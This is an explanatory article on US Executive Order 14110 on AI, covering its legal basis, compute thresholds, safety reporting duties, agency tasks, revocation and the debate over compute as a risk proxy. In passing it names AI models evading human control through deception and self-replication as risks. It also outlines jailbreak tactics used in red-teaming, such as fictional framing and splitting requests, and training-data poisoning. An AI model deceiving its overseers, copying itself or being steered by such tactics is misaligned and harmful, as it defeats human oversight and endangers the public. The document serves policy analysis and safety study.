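# US Executive Order 14110 on Artificial Intelligence, from Issuance to Revocation

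## Executive orders, statutes and US AI policy before October 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023. It was the first US measure to require developers of the largest AI models to report to the government on their training runs, security and safety tests. It also gave federal agencies about 150 tasks. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, after 448 days in force. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 orders and memoranda that Trump revoked together.

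### Where an executive order gets its force

An executive order is a written directive from the president to the executive branch. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, but presidents have done so since George Washington and the practice is now beyond dispute. The legal effect of a particular order can still be disputed. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide written for Congress, an order must rest on a power that the Constitution grants the president directly or that Congress has delegated by statute. Harry Truman, for example, used his constitutional power as commander in chief to desegregate the armed forces in 1948. Few orders on domestic matters can rest on the Constitution alone, so most of them rely on a statute.

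The Supreme Court set the limit in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a national strike for 9 April 1952. A few hours before it was due to begin, Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. He cited no specific statute, and the government's lawyers argued that the emergency gave him "inherent power" to act. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion rejected this argument, holding that such an order needs a basis in a statute or the Constitution and that Truman's had neither. Some statutes did allow seizure under certain conditions, including the Defense Production Act, on which Biden later relied. The government admitted that it had not met those conditions and called that Act's procedure "much too cumbersome" for the crisis.

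Courts have since relied more on a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson than on Black's opinion. Jackson argued that presidential power varies with the position Congress has taken. It is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, and judges then give the president the widest latitude. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president is in a "zone of twilight", where Jackson expected events to matter more than legal theory. Power is at its "lowest ebb" when the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had already provided other ways to take over a plant.

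Once a president names a statute as the basis for an order, the dispute is usually about how much power that statute grants. Richards describes cases that went each way. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld limits on entry to the United States because the immigration statute left the decision almost wholly to the president. In 1996, a federal appeals court struck down Bill Clinton's order against giving federal contracts to firms that permanently replaced lawful strikers. Presidents tend to get more leeway on national security and foreign affairs than on domestic matters, which is one reason the legal framing of an AI order matters. The main statute on agency procedure does not let courts review the president's own acts, but it does let them review what an agency does to carry out an order, so a company that objects to a duty will often sue the agency.

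### What it takes to undo each instrument

An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or a president replaces it. A president can replace it without a vote, notice or a stated reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) quotes Ed Gillespie, a counselor to George W. Bush, who said of one Bush order in 2008 that future presidents would have to "repeal or live with" it. It also traces an order on union notices that four successive presidents issued and reversed in turn.

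The table ranks the tools that the federal government has used on AI, from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Instrument | What it takes to undo it | Hold over a private company |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | The company stops complying | Reputation, for the most part |
| Agency guidance | The agency withdraws or rewrites it | Indirect, for example through government purchasing |
| Executive order | The sitting president signs a new order | Only where a statute supports the duty |
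| Finished regulation | The agency proposes a repeal, takes public comment and gives reasons that can survive in court; or Congress passes a law against it | Binding |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress pass a repeal and the president signs it, or two-thirds of each house override a veto; or a court strikes it down | Binding |

The largest gap is between the third row and the fourth. A president can cancel an order in an afternoon, whereas repealing a regulation commonly takes a year or more and can draw a lawsuit. The ranking is a little too simple, because guidance is formally weaker than an order but can outlast the order that called for it if nobody withdraws it. When Barack Obama revoked two of Bush's orders on rulemaking in 2009, he had to tell agencies separately to rescind the rules and guidelines that implemented them.

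Congress can also write an executive order's content into law, or ratify it less directly. For example, the committee that reviews foreign investment in US companies began under a series of executive orders, and Congress gave it its own statute in 2007.

### The two statutes behind the order

Most of Order 14110 instructed agencies to write guidance, run studies and draw up plans, which a president can generally ask of subordinates under existing powers. But Biden needed statutes to impose duties on private companies, and the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) cites two.

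The Defense Production Act (DPA) dates from September 1950, early in the Korean War. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023) describes three parts that are still active. The president can require a company to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other customers, can offer loans and purchases to expand production, and can demand information. The power to demand information, in section 705, is the one that mattered for AI. The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* entitles the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to require reports, and to inspect a company's books and premises, so far as this is necessary or appropriate to administering the Act. Obama delegated the power to the secretary of commerce in 2012. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, has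 mostly used it to survey industries about their capacity and weak points. The bureau must first define the purpose of an inquiry and check that no adequate data already exist elsewhere. Once the bureau tried to write a rule for AI, people disputed whether a power used mostly for industry surveys could support continuing reports on AI safety.

The DPA expires unless Congress renews it. Congress had done so 53 times by 2023, sometimes late. The Act lapsed in October 1990, for example, and Congress revived it retroactively the following August. When Biden signed the order, nearly all of the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2025. Later extensions moved the date to 30 January 2026 and then to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill to extend the Act to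 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The information power continues for two years after the Act expires.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 applies only after the president has declared a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Act's text, in a copy released by the Brennan Center for Justice (2020), also lets the president require "any person" to keep full records of such transactions and to provide complete information about them under oath. Biden relied on an emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which Obama had declared in April 2015, for rules on American cloud companies whose foreign customers train large models. IEEPA would have been a poor fit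 for an American developer training a model on its own machines, which is presumably why the order put such a developer's duties under the DPA.

### Training compute and red-teaming

Two technical ideas run through the order. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that goes into making a model. A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, and training consists of adjusting them again and again against a mass of text or other data until the model's outputs improve. Each adjustment takes many multiplications and additions. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

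training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 operations, or 1.2 × 10^24.

A developer can also calculate the same quantity from the hardware. Running 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, for 100 days at 40 percent of their capacity takes about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. The order's main threshold was 10^26, nearly three times as much. It covered "integer or floating-point operations", meaning arithmetic on whole numbers or on the computer's version of decimals, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by changing number format.

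Regulators like this measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. But it is only a proxy, because a better training method can produce the same abilities with less computation, and a large model is not necessarily dangerous.

Red-teaming tests a model's behavior directly. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. The Federal Register text defines it for AI as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often in a controlled setting and together with the developer. A tester might try to get a chatbot to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, first by asking outright, then by inventing a fictional scene or splitting the request into harmless-looking questions. The developer records which attempts worked and changes the model or its filters, and then the testers try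 again. Failing to find a flaw is only weak evidence that none exists, since a more skilled or more patient attacker might still find a way in.

### US AI policy before the order

Before October 2023, federal AI policy dealt mainly with research funding and the government's own use of the technology. Trump signed an order in February 2019 that told agencies to prioritize AI research and open more of their data to researchers. Another order, in December 2020, set principles for agencies' own use of AI and required them to publish inventories of their AI uses. Agencies complied unevenly. Sorelle Friedler, writing for Brookings (2024), noted that the Justice Department listed only four uses in its 2023 inventory. None was facial recognition, although government auditors had found that the department used it extensively.

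Congress passed one substantial AI statute in this period, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defense bill, after both houses overrode Trump's veto. The chapter headings in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* cover a coordinating office, an interagency committee, an advisory committee, research institutes, and programs at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. The Act put no safety duties on companies that build AI. Biden's order took its definition of artificial intelligence from the Act.

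The same law directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, to develop a framework for managing AI risk. NIST published the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, was also advisory. It set out five principles, including privacy and protection from algorithmic bias.

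On 21 July 2023 the administration announced voluntary commitments from seven frontier AI developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test models before release, to share information about risks with governments and each other, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. They also agreed to publish what their systems could and could not do. Eight more companies joined in September. Much of this reappeared in the order in October, including the testing and the protection of weights. But several of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the White House had no means of its own to enforce them. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulation on the same subjects took effect.

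No such regulation was close to adoption. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. In September, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a series of closed forums on AI, and two senators published an outline for a licensing law. Congress had still passed no law on frontier models by the end of October. A year later, Courtney Radsch, also writing for Brookings, complained of an "appalling absence of legislation by Congress" to rein in the large technology companies.

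Officials said they chose an executive order mostly for speed. When Biden signed it, his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, told the Associated Press that the president had wanted the government to move faster than its normal pace because the technology was moving faster than that too. The order's preamble likewise says that the speed of AI's progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment". An order suits that aim because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, a president can act without waiting for Congress to legislate or for an agency to finish a rule.

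The state of Congress was probably as good a reason to act by executive order. The House had no elected Speaker between 3 and 25 October 2023 and could pass almost nothing, and Biden signed the order five days after the House elected one. The administration had said in July that it would pursue both an executive order and legislation, and at the signing Biden said that Congress still needed to act.

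## October 2023: the order's compute thresholds and safety reporting duties

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 contains the duties for private companies that Biden based on the Defense Production Act and IEEPA. It gave the secretary of commerce until 28 January 2024, 90 days after signing, to "require" reports from developers of the largest AI models and owners of the largest computing clusters. Companies had no duty to report until the Commerce Department asked for the information. Its Bureau of Industry and Security did so first through a survey and later through a proposed rule that it never finalized.

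### The models the order covered

The order applied to "dual-use foundation models". Dual-use is an export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses, and a foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. To meet the definition in the Federal Register text, a model must be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision. A self-supervised model learns by predicting missing pieces of the data, such as the next word, instead of learning from examples that people have labeled. The model must also have at least tens of billions of parameters, be useful in a wide range of contexts, and either perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does.

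The order gives three examples of such tasks:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets;
- permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

Security officials were already familiar with weapons and hacking, but the concern about evading human control came mostly from AI safety research and was new to a presidential order. The wording does not specify who would do the deceiving, but the natural reading is that the model would.

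A model met the definition even if its developer supplied it with safeguards meant to stop users from reaching its dangerous abilities. This was sensible, since testers often get around such safeguards, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can usually train the safeguards away.

The definition is hard to apply in advance because nobody can know before training whether a model will help an amateur build a weapon, yet the government wanted to hear about training runs before they happened. Biden therefore told the secretary of commerce to define "technical conditions" that would determine which models and clusters were subject to reporting, and set interim thresholds. These applied to "any model" above them, so a developer did not have to judge whether its own model was dangerous. They could even cover a model outside the definition, such as a biology model that exceeded its threshold with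 only 5 billion parameters, well short of the "tens of billions" the definition required.

| What was covered | Interim threshold | Who would report |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI model | More than 10^26 operations in training | The developer |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | The developer |
| A computing cluster | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in a single datacenter, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second | The owner or holder |
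| A foreign customer's training run on an American cloud | More than 10^26 operations, on a cluster of the size above | The cloud company, once a regulation was in force |

### What developers and cluster owners had to report

A company developing a covered model, or "demonstrating an intent to develop" one, had to report "on an ongoing basis".

The first item a company had to report was any ongoing or planned work to train or produce a covered model, along with the physical and digital protections that kept the training process intact against "sophisticated threats". The protections concerned tampering more than theft, since an intruder who altered the training data or code could leave a hidden flaw in the finished model. The duty covered planned training, but the interim threshold referred to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The sensible reading is that a company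 had to report a run it expected to exceed the threshold, but the text leaves this unclear.

The company also had to report who owned the model's weights, who possessed them, and how it protected them. The owner and possessor can be different parties, for example when a developer keeps its weights on another company's servers. Protecting the weights matters because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer cannot get the copy back.

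Any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This duty applied whatever the cluster was used for, so an investor who built a datacenter that size but never trained a model would still have had to report. The duty to report on models covered only "companies", so on a plain reading a university that trained a large model would not have had to report.

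### The limits of the red-teaming duty

Section 4.2 required developers to share the results of red-teaming but did not instruct them to run any tests. People often describe the order as having required the red-teaming itself. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) says in its introduction that the order required developers to "conduct red-teaming", although its summary more accurately describes a duty to share results.

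What a developer had to report was its model's performance in red-team testing "based on guidance developed by NIST", with a description of the steps it had taken to meet safety objectives. NIST had 270 days to write that guidance, until 26 July 2024, which was about six months after reporting was due to begin. For the period in between, the Federal Register text told developers to include the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four topics:

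- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them;
- the use of software or tools "to influence real or virtual events";
- the possibility that the model could replicate or spread itself.

A company that had run no tests on these topics could truthfully report that it had no results. This is slightly less clear after NIST's guidance, because a duty to report performance in a certain kind of test might seem to assume that the company runs the test. That assumption is a weak basis for a legal duty, however, and the guidance was voluntary. The gap probably mattered little for the leading developers, which had promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models and so would have had results to report. It would have mattered more for a newcomer that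 had made no such promise.

The four topics also only partly match the definition's three dangers. The interim list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as deception of human overseers. It does include self-replication, which is related to deception of overseers because a model that has copied itself to other machines is harder to shut down. The topic about influencing events is vague enough to cover a model that operates other software, one that runs propaganda accounts, or both.

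Section 4.2 also gave the government no power to order further tests, demand changes to a model, pause a training run or block a release, and it set no standard for a model to meet. A developer could have reported that its model gave real help to would-be makers of biological weapons and released it the next day without breaching the section. Officials would at least have known, and could have tried persuasion or looked for another legal power.

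These limits follow largely from section 705 of the Defense Production Act. Biden would have needed a different law to require a license. A light duty was arguably also appropriate because compute is only a rough measure of risk. Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder the measure of risk, the less burdensome and less final the requirements attached to it should be. On that view, a compute threshold can justify requiring reports but should not by itself determine whether a model may be sold.

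### How large the thresholds were

The thresholds for models and clusters fit together. A cluster at the reporting threshold could perform 10^20 operations per second, so to reach 10^26 it would need

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or 11.6 days. No real training run goes that fast, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 percent utilization, the run would take 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days. The cluster threshold therefore described a machine that could train a threshold model in about a month.

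The number of chips in such a cluster depends on the chip. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when Biden signed the order, performs about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the threshold came to about 100,000 H100s. Heim and Koessler give 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second for its predecessor, the A100, which puts the threshold at about 320,000 chips. The order did not specify a number format, which makes these counts ambiguous. An H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which would lower the threshold to about 50,000 chips. An owner who read "theoretical maximum" literally would have had to use the faster figure if the format was suitable for training.

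A developer could also cross 10^26 operations on a smaller cluster by training for longer. With 25,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization, the run would take about 116 days. The developer would have had to report the model, but nobody would have had to report the cluster. The interim threshold also counted only machines in a single datacenter, so nobody would have had to report machines spread across several smaller sites. The threshold required fast links because training a large model splits the work among many chips that must exchange results constantly, and poorly connected machines are of limited use for this.

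In 2023 very few places could have met the cluster threshold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power in May 2026 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, enough for 200 threshold clusters if it were grouped that way. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that capacity has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, the world would have had roughly a million H100 equivalents in October 2023, enough for about ten threshold clusters, and most of that capacity was scattered.

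Training compute can be estimated with the rule of thumb C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. A model reaches the 10^26-operation threshold when N × D is about 1.67 × 10^25.

| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) needed to reach 10^26 | Tokens (D) needed to reach 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1,670 trillion | 1.67 trillion |
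| 100 billion | 167 trillion | 167 billion |
| 1 trillion | 16.7 trillion | 16.7 billion |

Training a 10-billion-parameter model could hardly take 10^26 operations, since its developer would run out of training text long before that point. In practice, the general threshold implied a model with hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

The threshold of 10^26 operations also implied a large budget. Heim and Koessler estimate that computing for a training run of that size costs about $70 million, against $7 million for 10^25. They assume an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic, and they exclude staff and experiments. Their estimate implies that the chips run at about 70 percent of their peak speed. At 40 percent, the larger run would take 69 million chip-hours and cost about $125 million at the same rental price.

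A training run at the biological threshold of 10^23 operations costs a thousandth as much as one at the general threshold, or roughly $70,000 to $125,000, and 1,000 H100s could finish it in about three days. Biden gave no reason in the order for the lower number. Presumably officials thought that a specialized model trained on DNA or protein sequences could become dangerous at a much smaller scale than a general chatbot. That may well be right, but the lower threshold could apply to a small biotechnology company as easily as to a large AI developer.

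### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

The rest of section 4.2 concerns American cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet. These provisions rely on IEEPA, so they deal only with foreign customers. The fear was that a hostile group or government could rent American machines to train a model for cyberattacks, without the owner knowing who the customer was.

Biden told the secretary of commerce to propose regulations on two subjects. The first proposal, due in 90 days, would require American cloud companies to report when a foreign person used their services to train a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity", and to identify that customer. Many foreign customers buy through foreign resellers, which rent American computing power and rent it out again. The American company would have to stop supplying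 any foreign reseller that did not pass on the same information about its own customers.

The other proposal, due in 180 days, would require foreign resellers to verify the identity of anyone who opened or kept an account, much as banks do with new customers. The Federal Register text lists the records resellers would have to keep, including each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and the IP addresses and times at which the customer connected. The secretary could exempt cloud companies from these requirements for particular resellers, customers or types of account, for instance where a reseller followed good security practices.

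The interim trigger for training-run reports was narrower than the one for American developers, because a run had to both exceed 10^26 operations and take place on a cluster above the 10^20 threshold. A customer using all 60,000 H100s in a datacenter could have passed 10^26 operations in about seven weeks without triggering a report. These provisions had no lower threshold for biological models, presumably because the emergency behind them concerned cyberattacks. The Commerce Department published its proposed rule in January 2024, but it would not bind anyone until the department finalized it.

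### The argument over compute as a trigger

Heim and Koessler, who wrote their paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, think training compute is the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look, largely because it can be estimated early. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts, so a regulator can ask for precautions, such as protection against theft, during training.

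They also argue that the measure is hard to cheat. A company might tune a model to score badly on a particular test, but with a given training method it cannot cut compute without weakening the model. A cloud company can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or design. And because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small firms and universities. The order's general threshold is high enough to do this, but its biological one is not.

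They argue only that compute correlates with risk, through a series of links. More compute predictably lowers a model's loss, which is its error in predicting data, following patterns that researchers call scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to go with greater risk. Each link is loose. Abilities sometimes appear to jump while the loss falls smoothly, and on some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. They conclude that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk and should serve only as an initial filter, with tests of the model's abilities deciding what safeguards it needs. They think the order mostly met that standard.

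Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued against compute thresholds in 2024, questioning whether training compute was a good proxy for risk and warning that any threshold might quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that this criticism pays too little attention to a threshold's purpose as a first filter. Their reply seems right about harmless models that the filter catches, since the developer fills in some forms and little is lost. But if the filter misses a dangerous model, no later stage corrects the error, because the model is never examined more closely. The important question is therefore how often capable models stay below the threshold.

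Better algorithms and post-training could both push them there. Heim and Koessler expected better algorithms to weaken the threshold gradually. Post-training is further training after the main run (pretraining). It includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements after the main run can help as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in compute. Yet they recommended leaving post-training out of the count, partly because it usually added only about 1 percent to the operations, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of for a general model.

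Section 4.2 of the order refers only to the computing power used to train a model, so a developer near the threshold could have argued for or against counting fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and a recital counts both activities, as well as pretraining, toward that total.

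### Where models stand against 10^26

No publicly known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order. Counts of the models that have passed that threshold since are partly guesswork, because developers seldom publish the figure and outsiders have to infer it from hardware, prices and speed. Some leading models turned out to be smaller than people assumed. In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a correction by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. Anthropic had told Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a month after Trump revoked the order, was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger.

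On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes post-training. If the order's interim thresholds had still applied in 2026, Anthropic would not have had to report on most of its new models, even with post-training counted.

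Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in backslashN's thread, points out that the statement covers "most" models, so Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, the threshold would have covered the company's strongest systems but missed a tier of very capable ones below them.

Nesov's revisions show how uncertain outside estimates are. Nesov had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. After the statement, Nesov lowered the guess for the model's active parameters (those it uses for any one token) from 650 billion to 450 billion, and for training data from 120 tokens per parameter to 60. Under the rule C = 6ND, these two fairly modest changes reduce the estimate from 3.0 × 10^26 to 7.3 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

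Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid algorithmic progress and argues that compute is no longer a sufficient guide to a model's capabilities. Some of the evidence concerns reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index that Anthropic builds from many capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. Comparisons between the two companies are rough, because the companies measure loss on different data and the test conditions varied. The three Sonnet models are a cleaner comparison, and they are evidence against the advice to ignore post-training, since they show that models that look identical after pretraining can differ considerably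 by the time customers use them.

A model's scale can also overstate its capabilities. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes xAI's Grok 4 as pretrained on more data than any earlier model, but not markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. A threshold based on scale would treat Grok 4 as the greater concern, though tests of the models' capabilities gave little support for that.

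Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested in November 2026 that companies use pretraining loss to set common limits on the development of advanced AI. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan warned that limiting pretraining alone could lead developers to do more reinforcement learning, which carries its own safety risks. Anthropic instead proposed combining tests of a finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and a measure of how far AI is itself building new AI systems. This proposal is closer to the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model than to its compute thresholds. But nobody can test a finished model before it exists, and that difficulty led Biden's officials to use compute thresholds in the first place.

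Biden's order let the secretary of commerce update the compute thresholds without a new order or a vote in Congress, which is useful because such thresholds go out of date quickly. The secretary was to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them "as needed on a regular basis", after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence. The phrase "technical conditions" also seems broad enough to have let a secretary add criteria other than compute. California later put the same 10^26 figure into a statute.

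It is less clear whether a secretary should have raised or lowered the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it. They note that experience might show that models just above the threshold are harmless, and that falling prices let more small firms reach it. They cite an estimate that, for machine-learning chips, the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would have covered many more models, but by their figures a training run of that size cost only about $7 million in 2024, which a well-funded startup could afford.

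## October 2023 to January 2025: what federal agencies were told to do and what they did

Biden's Executive Order 14110 grouped its instructions to federal agencies under eight principles: safety and security; innovation and competition; workers; equity and civil rights; consumers, patients, passengers and students; privacy; the government's own use of AI; and American leadership abroad.

*By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts 150 requirements in the order, covering more than 50 federal bodies. The total depends on where one requirement ends and the next begins. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, said only that there were more than 100. Offices within the Executive Office of the President had 25 requirements, and the Commerce Department had 24.

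Stanford counted 108 requirements with deadlines, and 94 percent of those deadlines fell within a year. In November 2023, Stanford HAI suggested that agencies might already have been working on many of the tasks, and that the White House wanted to finish as much as possible before Biden's term ended because a new president could revoke the order.

### How much of the order concerned frontier safety

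The table groups the requirements by subject, using the labels in Stanford HAI's public tracker. The last two rows are estimates based on the institute's statement that the sections on safety, innovation and government use made up around two-thirds of the total.

| Subject | Requirements | Share of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards, testing and reporting for AI models | 8 | 5% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 6 | 4% |
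| Critical infrastructure and cybersecurity | 9 | 6% |
| Other safety tasks (AI-generated content, federal data, military use) | 7 | 5% |
| Immigration | 11 | 7% |
| Competition | 8 | 5% |
| Research, patents and copyright | 17 | 11% |
| Workers | 6 | 4% |
| Civil rights | 14 | 9% |
| The government's own use of AI, including hiring | about 34 | 23% |
| Everything else, including consumers, privacy and foreign policy | about 30 | 20% |

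Only eight requirements dealt directly with standards, testing and reporting for AI models. Two more, on cloud companies with foreign customers, appear in the tracker under cybersecurity. Adding those and the six on weapons of mass destruction brings frontier safety to 16 requirements, about a tenth of the order's total. Stanford's broader grouping, which includes work on power grids, banks and government networks, has 23 requirements, or 15 percent.

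Civil rights, labor, privacy, competition, immigration and the government's own use of AI together accounted for roughly half of the requirements. Federal hiring was the largest single subject, with 21 requirements, almost as many as in Stanford's whole safety group.

Counting the requirements treats them as equally important, which they were not. Making developers report their largest training runs counts as one requirement, and so does asking the State Department to consider updating a 2009 list of skills for exchange visitors. Frontier safety accounted for a tenth of the requirements but a larger share of what the order set out to do.

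### The main safety tasks

| Task | Lead agency | Deadline | Status on 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI guidance (AI 600-1) | NIST | 26 July 2024 | Final since 26 July 2024 |
| Secure development guidance (SP 800-218A) | NIST | 26 July 2024 | Final since 26 July 2024 |
| Guidelines for dual-use foundation models (AI 800-1) | NIST, through the AI Safety Institute | 26 July 2024 | Second draft, open for comment |
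| Tools and testbeds for evaluating models | Energy Department | 26 July 2024 | In use |
| Framework for screening DNA orders | White House science office | 27 April 2024 | Issued 29 April 2024; condition on federal grants due to start in 2025 |
| Report on open-weight models | National Telecommunications and Information Administration | 26 July 2024 | Published |
| AI Safety and Security Board | Department of Homeland Security | None | In place since April 2024 |

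Biden told NIST to write a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. The companion, AI 600-1, lists 12 risks and just over 200 actions for managing them, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*. The risks include easier cyberattacks, hate speech, disinformation and made-up answers. The document is voluntary, so an organization can choose the actions that suit its goals, or none.

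SP 800-218A extends NIST's existing advice on writing secure software to AI. The main new risk it covers is poisoned training data. Someone who slips false examples into the data can change how the finished model behaves, for instance by making an image system mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. NIST advises developers to examine their data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering.

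AI 800-1 matters most for frontier models, and NIST did not finish it before the revocation. Biden wanted guidelines to help developers, especially those of dual-use foundation models, red-team their systems. On the day they were due, NIST's new AI Safety Institute (US AISI) published a first draft with seven approaches to preventing misuse of a model, for example to develop biological weapons or attack computer networks. US AISI (2025) released a second draft on 15 January 2025 and asked for comments by 15 March. Trump revoked the order on 20 January, and it is unclear whether NIST ever issued a final version.

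If a draft does not count as guidance, the delay kept the order's interim rule for reporting red-team results in force for as long as the order lasted. The draft dealt with people who deliberately misuse a model, so it did little about the danger of a model evading human control, which the order's definition included.

NIST also released Dioptra, free software that lets users run a chosen type of attack against a model and measure how much worse the model performs. The release was part of NIST's response to an instruction to help make testing environments available.

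The secretary of energy had to plan and build tools for judging whether an AI model's outputs could create nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure or energy-security threats. The department was an obvious choice because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Biden wanted the tools to assess both existing models and "near-term extrapolations" of AI's abilities, and he told the department to develop guardrails against the same threats. In October 2024, the White House reported that the department had already used its tools to test models for nuclear risk. It did not name the models or give results, which is understandable where nuclear secrets are involved but means outsiders cannot check the report.

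**Screening DNA orders.** Specialized companies make DNA and related molecules (nucleic acids) from sequences that customers send as text. A person who used AI to design a dangerous virus would still need someone to make it, so screening orders could stop an attack regardless of which AI model was used. In a published framework, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked suppliers to compare orders with known sequences of concern and to check who is buying.

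The framework only encouraged suppliers to do this. To strengthen it, Biden told every agency that funds life-science research to make its grantees buy from suppliers that follow the framework. Agencies had until 26 October 2024 to set that condition, and at the end of that month the White House said the condition would apply from 2025. Homeland Security had to find ways to stress-test the screening, and by then it had produced what the White House called an initial framework with principles.

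Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which helps researchers and small companies but also lets people remove the model's safeguards. Biden asked the Commerce Department to consult the public and send him a report with recommendations. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration received hundreds of comments. Its report, published at the end of July 2024, advised the government to monitor open-weight models for signs of danger but not to restrict them for the time being.

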